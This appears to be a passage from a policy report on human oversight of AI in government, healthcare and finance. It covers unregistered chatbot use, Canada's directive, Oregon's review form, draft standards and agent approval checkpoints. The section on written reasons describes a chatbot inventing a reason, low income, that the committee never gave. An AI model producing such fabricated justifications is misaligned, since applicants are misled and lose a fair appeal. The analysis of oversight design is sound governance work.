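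Ko (2026) proposes placing controls at the points where a clinical AI system produces, explains and communicates its outputs. For a predictive tool, these controls would include a check on how many alerts it sends to staff. This would bring governance much closer to where the radiologist uses the tool, though an alert count doesn't measure whether the radiologist responded correctly.

### A chatbot nobody registered

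A benefits officer pastes an applicant's file into a free public chatbot, asks whether the applicant qualifies, and follows the answer. The office has no risk assessment, supplier contract or log for the chatbot, because no manager knows the officer uses it.

Canada's rules would cover this use, because the Government of Canada's *Guide on the Scope of the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* includes chatbots that officers use to recommend a course of action. But the directive gives its duties to a senior official, who cannot assess a tool they do not know about. Under the EU AI Act, the office might become the provider of a high-risk system, because the officer has used a general-purpose chatbot to judge eligibility for public benefits. It is doubtful, though, whether unauthorised use counts as use under the office's authority.

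Ordinary administrative law still treats the decision as the office's own, so the applicant can appeal, but they won't know to mention the chatbot.

The National Academies' *Human and Organizational Factors in AI Risk Management* (2025), the proceedings of a US workshop, includes a disagreement about using tools for purposes they weren't intended for. Ravi Parikh of the University of Pennsylvania argued that this is common and can teach an organisation what the tools are good for. Elish, another participant, cautioned that users may not know enough to choose suitable new purposes.

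An office can learn from unofficial AI use only if staff admit to it, and harsh penalties would probably discourage them from admitting it more than from doing it. The office would do better to offer an approved tool, let staff report past use without punishment, and recheck the decisions they made with unofficial tools.

### Reasons written after the decision

A housing committee refuses an application by three votes to two after four minutes of discussion. The secretary then asks a chatbot for a formal statement of reasons. It produces two pages about the applicant's income, which nobody mentioned at the meeting.

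If a committee rejects an application and then has an AI draft the statement of reasons, the decision is not AI-assisted, because the committee made it before anyone saw an output. The Government of Canada's scope guide places drafting documents outside the Directive on Automated Decision-Making, as an example of work that does not affect anyone's rights. But a statement of reasons arguably does affect them, since the applicant relies on it to decide whether and how to appeal. If the draft gives low income as the reason when the committee had no such objection, the applicant could prove that their income is high enough and still not have addressed the committee's actual reason.

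Oregon's form might not expose the problem either. The reviewer uses it to confirm that the output is factually correct and appropriate for use. Every figure in the two pages could be accurate, so to spot the problem the reviewer would have to realise that invented reasons are inappropriate even when they are true.

Committees asked clerks to write up their reasons long before chatbots existed, and people have always rationalised their decisions. But a clerk has usually attended the meeting, so can leave out a reason that nobody gave. An easy safeguard is for each member to write down their main reason in one sentence before anyone opens the chatbot. The AI can then improve the wording, and an appeal body can compare the result with what the members wrote.

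### Rejecting a correct output

Frameworks mostly treat the power to override an AI system as a protection. Suppose a system correctly recommends granting a disability benefit, but the officer rejects the recommendation and the applicant gets nothing. On paper, oversight has worked, because a competent person used their authority to override the system. The applicant may win an appeal, but the appeal will concern this claim and not how often the officer makes the same mistake.

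The Government of Canada's *Text changes to the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* (2024) proposed two changes that would help. Departments would document human overrides and use them to find and correct problems. When they refused a benefit, they would also have to explain how officers used the system's output, except at the lowest impact level. If the system had recommended approval, the applicant would learn this, which is useful evidence for an appeal.

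But officers would know this too and, as with other override reports, some might stop disagreeing. The office could reduce this pressure by re-examining a random sample of agreements as well as overrides. If it checked 50 of each every month, it could eventually estimate how many errors its officers catch and how many they add.

### Hundreds of steps under one approval

An AI agent carries out a task by choosing and taking a series of actions. Suppose the pension fund's trustee approves a plan to move $50 million into corporate bonds, and an agent then takes 400 steps, such as looking up prices, choosing bonds and placing orders. If each step has a 99.9% chance of being right and errors are independent, the chance that at least one is wrong is 33%.

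The trustee approved the plan but may never have seen the name of a bond that later defaulted. How much the trustee decided depends partly on what the approval button does. *Responsibility Boundaries for Agentic Systems* (Lo, Alaoui Ismaili and Dessureault, 2026) distinguishes an approval bound to one operation from a checkpoint that lets the program continue. If approvals are bound to one operation, the trustee might approve the purchase of one bond at a stated price, and the agent could not use that approval for anything else. At a checkpoint, the trustee clicks "continue" on a button that could look identical, without necessarily knowing what the agent will do next. That click therefore doesn't show that the trustee approved a particular purchase, as a bound approval would.

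Requiring approval for every step would not solve the problem. At the loan officer's pace of 96 seconds each, 400 approvals would take almost 11 hours, and the trustee would soon stop reading the requests.

Koch and Wellbrock (2026), in *Beyond Task Success*, suggest a way to choose which steps need a check. From 24 research papers and official documents, they conclude that frameworks such as ISO/IEC 42001 and NIST's define obligations but do not settle where a running system should check an approval threshold. The frameworks also leave open what evidence an investigator would need to reconstruct a disputed action. Koch and Wellbrock propose four questions about any rule for an agent:

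- Can the software observe the relevant event before or as it happens?
- Is the rule clear enough to apply automatically?
- Can the software intervene early enough?
- Can someone later reconstruct from the records whether the agent followed the rule?

A rule that the trustee must approve any order above $1 million passes easily, so the software can hold those orders for approval. "Buy only prudent bonds" fails the second question and needs human judgement. If 20 of the 400 steps place orders and the others only gather information, the trustee could review the 20 orders in 32 minutes. But an outdated default rate from one of the other 380 steps could make all 20 orders unsound, so somebody should also spot-check those steps.

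Koch and Wellbrock would also require a minimum record of evidence for each action that changes something outside the agent. They illustrate the proposal with a purchasing agent but have not tested it in an experiment. They also mention NIST's 2026 AI Agent Standards Initiative, which deals with agents' identity and authorisation. That work could help establish which agent acted and with whose permission, but not whether the person who gave it understood what they were allowing.

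As the trustee approves fewer steps, more responsibility moves to whoever set the agent's limits. In a well-run fund, that would be the board, and its minutes should record why it set the limit at $1 million rather than $5 million.

### Oversight standards in draft

Standards bodies are working on two documents about human oversight. One is ISO/IEC's *Information technology — Artificial intelligence — Guidance for human oversight of AI systems* (2025), numbered 42105, which entered a 12-week ballot as a draft on 24 November 2025. It applies to all types of organisation and to an AI system's whole life cycle. Because it is guidance, it may give hospitals better methods, but it won't require hospitals to use them.

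The European draft, prEN 18229-3, could have more effect because it is meant to support the AI Act. DIN, the German standards body, published the English text, *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026), on 7 August 2026 and took comments until 7 October. Portail Qualité, a Luxembourg government site, lists the draft as still under development, although the European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC (2025) had adopted exceptional measures to speed up their work on AI.

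The draft has clauses on reaction time, overloaded overseers, and how people disregard, override or reverse an output. It also has one on testing for automation bias, which comes closer to a test of joint performance than anything in the table. This would be new, since *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) described the standards for checking compliance with oversight rules as still in development.

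The European standard would therefore add control over the product. Its effect on the decision is less certain, because CEN and CENELEC's *AI trustworthiness framework* is intended mainly for organisations that put AI systems on the market or into service. For example, a developer might test its scan-checking tool with rested radiologists who have five minutes per scan, while a hospital using the tool allows 20 seconds.

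The instructions for use could connect the two. VDE, a German engineering association, expected the standard to cover what providers tell deployers about the competence overseers need. If the developer also stated the reading time used in its tests as a condition of use, a hospital that gave its readers much less time would be departing from the instructions, which Article 26 of the AI Act will require it to follow.

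### Canada's directive

Canada's directive took effect in 2019 and binds most federal departments. It covers systems that assist or replace an officer's judgement. For each system, an assistant deputy minister or another named person is responsible for duties such as assessing its impact, training employees and monitoring outcomes.

The Government of Canada's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool* uses 65 questions about risk and 41 about mitigation to assign each system to one of four impact levels. According to the government's *Guide to Peer Review of Automated Decision Systems*, systems at level II or higher need expert review. At levels III and IV, a human must make the final decision. The department's deputy head must also approve a level III system before use, and the Treasury Board must approve a level IV system. These are real controls because an expert can find a fault, or a senior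 official can refuse approval, before the system affects anyone.

However, credit for safeguards can remove the requirement for a human decision. A system with 90 of the 169 possible risk points scores 53%, which puts it in level III. If the department earns at least 80% of the mitigation points, the tool deducts 15% from the risk score. The result is about 45%, or level II, where the system may decide without a person. That may be reasonable if the safeguards work, but the points come from the department's own answers. The instructions also tell departments to choose the lowest-scoring option when they don't know an answer, so not knowing about a risk can lower the rating.

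The directive may add only a signature to the final decision. The 2023 text requires a human to decide at the higher levels, but neither it nor the 2024 proposal sets a minimum time or maximum caseload, so an officer who signed 300 files a day could satisfy the requirement. The proposed record of overrides would help more than the signature, because a manager who saw three overrides in 10,000 files should at least ask why.

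Canada's *Progress on AI in government* reports that the government amended the directive on 24 June 2025, partly to strengthen senior-level accountability and improve testing and monitoring. Those changes are worthwhile, but making a senior official accountable for a system does not give the officer more time to read a file.

### Oregon's review form

The Oregon form, dated 16 June 2026, addresses the individual reviewer more directly. Before releasing an AI output, the reviewer should honestly be able to say, "I am responsible for this. If this is wrong, it's on me", and be comfortable with that.

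Agencies must specify what the reviewer checks, who may do the review and who gives final approval. In the low-risk example, the reviewer scans the output and verifies facts that would cause harm if wrong, such as names, dates and amounts. For repetitive work such as reading scanned forms, checking a sample may be enough. Higher-risk uses need a more detailed account of the risks and concrete safeguards. A log of reviews is optional. An existing step, such as signing a document or closing a ticket, often counts as the review.

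This is sensible for an internal memo and takes little effort. The declaration could improve some reviews, because a conscientious person may hesitate to make it about a text they have not read. But it only shows that the reviewer is willing to take the blame, not that they were able to find the error. A busy reviewer with no access to the source documents might make it sincerely.

By itself, the declaration adds only a signature, and in a badly run office it could create a moral crumple zone. The list of facts to check adds some control. The form would add more control if reviewers also had to say whether they had enough time and evidence to find a mistake, and if the agency treated a "no" as a reason to fix the workload.

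### What the National Academies workshop proposed

The National Academies held the workshop's sessions in June and July 2024, and the proceedings appeared in 2025. The workshop's task was to explore approaches that could go into a more detailed guidance document to accompany the NIST framework. Individual participants made the proposals, which are not recommendations of the Academies.

Jill Crisman of the UL Digital Safety Research Institute wanted outside bodies to certify the safety of AI tools, and hoped the public would report harms to a shared database. Missy Cummings of George Mason University proposed a chief AI officer for every organisation whose AI could cause harm. Marc Rotenberg of the Center for AI and Digital Policy would prohibit AI from making consequential decisions about people unless someone could fully explain its reasoning and the affected person could contest a bad outcome.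 Rotenberg's rule would offer applicants the most protection, but it would probably exclude many neural networks, including some that are more accurate than the people they assist. A chief AI officer without power over budgets and staffing would add little beyond another approval step.

The ideas about working conditions come closer to supplying what existing frameworks lack. Amy Edmondson of Harvard Business School argued that people must be able to raise safety concerns without fear of seeming incompetent or negative. Cristina Banks of the University of California, Berkeley, warned that rewarding staff for having no accidents can discourage them from reporting any. If a hospital praises its radiologists for a year without AI incidents, they might therefore stop reporting incidents. Several speakers preferred hands-on training to lectures, and Banks suggested paying staff for the time they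 spend in training.

The trade publication TechTarget's *Humans in the loop won't prevent AI disasters, experts say* emphasised the participants' doubts about human oversight. Cummings, for example, described a case in which people could monitor autonomous vehicles but not intervene to prevent a crash. Elish called for research into the different people and decision loops around an AI system. Such research could show whether each person is able to act.

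Banks also described a call centre that automated its easy calls. The remaining calls were all demanding, and without easy ones as a break, the workers became more stressed and anxious. The same could happen to a loan officer whose bank automates the routine applications and leaves only the disputed and complicated ones. Reviewing only difficult cases may still be the best use of the officer's time, but the bank should not assume that the officer can keep up the same pace all day.
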